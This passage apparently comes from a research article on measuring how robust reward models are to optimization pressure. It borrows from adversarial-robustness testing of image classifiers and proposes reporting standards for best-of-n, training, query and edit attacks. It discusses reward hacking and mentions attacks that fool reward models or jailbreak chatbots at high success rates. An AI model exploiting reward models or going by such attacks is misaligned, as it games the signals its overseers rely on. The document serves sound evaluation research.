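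*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines seven attacks that each look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on a given image. Those smallest changes give the whole curve of accuracy against ε, because accuracy at ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε. The search has a separate budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting every forward and backward pass. An algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the result most per added query, averaged over 17 defended classifiers. Under ℓ∞, for example, it gave 3,200 of the 4,000 queries to two versions of one attack and 800 to another attack.

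The researchers then tested these combinations on 13 other classifiers against AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used by the best-known public leaderboard. They scored each method by how close its curve came to the lowest curve their whole pool of attacks could produce. At 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. This score favors the combinations because it compares each method with the researchers' own pool. When scored by accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε instead, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers under ℓ2 but on only 5 under ℓ∞.

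Their evidence about rankings doesn't depend on the new attacks. When they varied ε under ℓ2 using AutoAttack alone, 17 of 20 defenses for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, moved at least five places in the ranking. The norm also affected their own ranking, which summarizes the whole curve: the defense that came first under ℓ∞ came 16th under ℓ2.

### What carries over to reward models

Testing a range of budgets carries over directly. The check that an unlimited attack succeeds has to change, because unlimited optimization against a good reward model might never lower gold reward. It should instead test whether the proxy reward rises as the budget grows. The token search that Tiwari and colleagues ran against the Qwen model fails this check. An attacker allowed to add up to 100 tokens can add none and keep the original score of 0.658, but the search ended at 0.437. This is stronger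 evidence that the search was weak than that the reward model is robust.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model. A tester could add a bonus to a reward model's score for any response containing a phrase that the reference policy writes once in 1,000 responses. Best-of-n should find the phrase when n is about 1,000, and a training run should find it after some number of steps. Comparing these budgets gives a rough conversion between their units, though only for defects like this one.

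Image researchers separate the limit on how much an image may change from the effort used to search for an attack within that limit. More effort can only lower a classifier's measured robustness, so Scionis and colleagues can reject a new defense after 4,000 queries if its robustness curve lies below that of an established defense tested with 12,000. For best-of-n and training, the search effort is itself the budget, and more of it can raise or lower gold reward. A reward model that yields less gold reward than another at 1 nat may yield more at 9, so it can't safely be rejected on the basis of a small budget.

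Some limits on effort are also more realistic than others. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. However, a product that keeps the best of 16 responses has a fixed limit of 16 samples.

Three other features of the image setting are missing:

- Reward models have no agreed small change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that resisting small changes was a necessary condition for a robust image classifier, though not a sufficient one, and it allowed researchers to compare methods. Attacks on language models usually have no such bound. A policy in training doesn't even start from a particular text.
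- Reward models have no exact gold label. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a cat, but gold reward usually comes from another model, which makes its own errors. Wahi therefore asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation really measures. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* avoids the problem by counting a success whenever obvious nonsense outscores GPT-5's answer, but this works only for failures that anyone can recognize.
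- An image attack treats each image separately, so a tester can run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image. A training run produces one policy for all prompts, and a different random seed may produce a different one. Testers need several runs and should report how much they vary.

### What to report

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* is a good model. For best-of-n, it gives the pool size (256 responses per prompt) and the KL ceiling at each n. For training, it gives 600 steps, 64 prompts with 8 responses each, a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a KL penalty of 0.005. A reader can work out that training took 307,200 queries. A complete report would include the following:

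- The whole curve, from no optimization to well past the intended use, because curves can cross. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures KL divergence every 50 training steps. Testers who also measure gold reward at those points can plot the whole curve for a training run.
- KL divergence per response and per token, with the average response length and the reference policy. The per-response and per-token figures can rank policies differently.
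- The largest n, the pool size and the number of prompts. With a pool of 256, the estimate at n = 256 rests on a single response per prompt.
- Training steps, with the learning rate, batch size, responses per prompt and KL penalty. The penalty can vary widely even within one paper. The four policies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1.
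- Queries used to train the attacker and queries used per prompt afterwards, as separate figures. The total per prompt depends on how many prompts the attacker will face.
- The edit limit, its unit (characters, words or tokens), and whether the attacker may delete text. A ban on deletion can put an exploit out of reach, as it did in the token search against the Qwen model.
- The gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores. Raw scores from two reward models have no common scale, and a tiny gain after a long search suggests that the attack failed.
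- Compute, in FLOPs, so that readers can judge who could afford the attack.
- The source of the gold reward, and the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. Aouad and colleagues show that the useful KL budget grows with that number.

Unreported attack settings can make later comparisons unreliable. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compared its defense with one by Tramèr and Boneh, who don't mention restarting their attacks from random points. Restarts might have lowered the earlier defense's accuracy, so its published figures may be too high.

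### Reducing a curve to one number

Leaderboards need a single number. Image researchers have used both the success rate at a fixed budget and the median size of the smallest successful change. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that these incompatible criteria make results hard to compare. For a reward model, the corresponding numbers are the result at a fixed budget and the smallest budget at which gold reward falls below its starting value.

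The table applies to models A and B from the earlier example and to a model C with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. Suppose these curves also describe training.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at 3.17 nats (best-of-64) | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence beyond which gold reward is below its start (nats) | 25 | 64 | 100 |
| Peak gold reward | 1.25 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 16 | 25 |

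The fixed budget ranks A first, although A has lost its entire gain at 25 nats, where B is still near its peak. The smallest-budget measure ranks C first, although C barely improves the policy at any budget. A reward model that gave random scores would do even better on this measure, because selecting at random never lowers average gold reward. The measure can also be impractical to compute, since best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to reach 25 nats. Peak gold reward and the budget at the peak are better numbers to publish, though they don't show how steeply gold reward falls afterwards.

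*Risk Under Pressure* shows a similar contrast in attacks on chatbots. One attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting its request, succeeded 97% to 99% of the time within ten queries against chat models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The compute needed to reach a 50% success rate differed more, at 15.5, 33.9 and 38.9 trillion FLOPs respectively, partly because each query to a larger model takes more compute. This measure cannot distinguish between attacks that fail to reach 50%. Against another model, two attacks succeeded 31% and 42% of the time, and both got a value of infinity.

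Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by dividing the area under each defense's curve by the area under the best curve that any mixture of the tested defenses could reach. Area is less suitable for reward models because it depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. When the curves are averaged up to 8 nats, model A leads 0.88 to 0.86 if the axis is the square root of KL divergence, but model B leads 1.11 to 1.09 if the axis is KL divergence itself.

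### Matching the unit to the use

| Who searches, and how | Main unit | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| A product keeps the best of several responses | Samples (n) | Sampling temperature, and whether selection repeats at each turn |
| A developer trains a policy | KL divergence per response | Steps, with the training settings |
| An outsider submits text and reads the scores | Queries | Queries used to train the attacker |
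| Someone alters a given answer | Edits | Queries used to find the edits |

The main unit in each row is the one that limits that search. A developer chooses n directly, so converting it to nats adds little unless the same test also includes a trained policy. In training, KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and the step count lets another developer compare the run with their own. An outsider usually can't compute KL divergence from the developer's policy, and is limited by the price of queries or by a rate limit. For altered answers, an edit limit alone is not enough, because a longer search within the same limit finds more successful edits.

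### One standard unit or several

A single standard unit would stop researchers from choosing whichever unit makes their reward model look best. AutoAttack did something similar for image defenses, where its fixed settings made dozens of them comparable on one leaderboard. KL divergence is the obvious candidate. Wahi uses its average over prompts as a common measure for attacks that change weights, select among outputs or rewrite prompts. For light-tailed rewards, KL divergence also provably limits the gain. *Risk Under Pressure* argues for compute by analogy with cryptography, where engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it.

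The case against a single unit is stronger. Gao and colleagues found that equal KL divergence does not mean equal pressure across optimization methods, and attacks that use equal compute can produce very different texts. A single standard would also encourage researchers to tune defenses to it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defense tested only against the attack used to train it will look more robust than it is, and Tramèr and Boneh's theorem suggests that hardening against one kind of attack may increase vulnerability to another. Nobody has proved such a trade-off for reward models, but researchers would be less likely to notice one if they all used the same unit.

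A separate standard for each use has fewer drawbacks. Everyone who tests best-of-n could use the same prompts, reference policy and values of n, and everyone who trains a policy could report KL divergence per response at each saved checkpoint. KL divergence takes little extra work to compute when the tester has the weights of both policies, so it can appear beside the main unit in every table.
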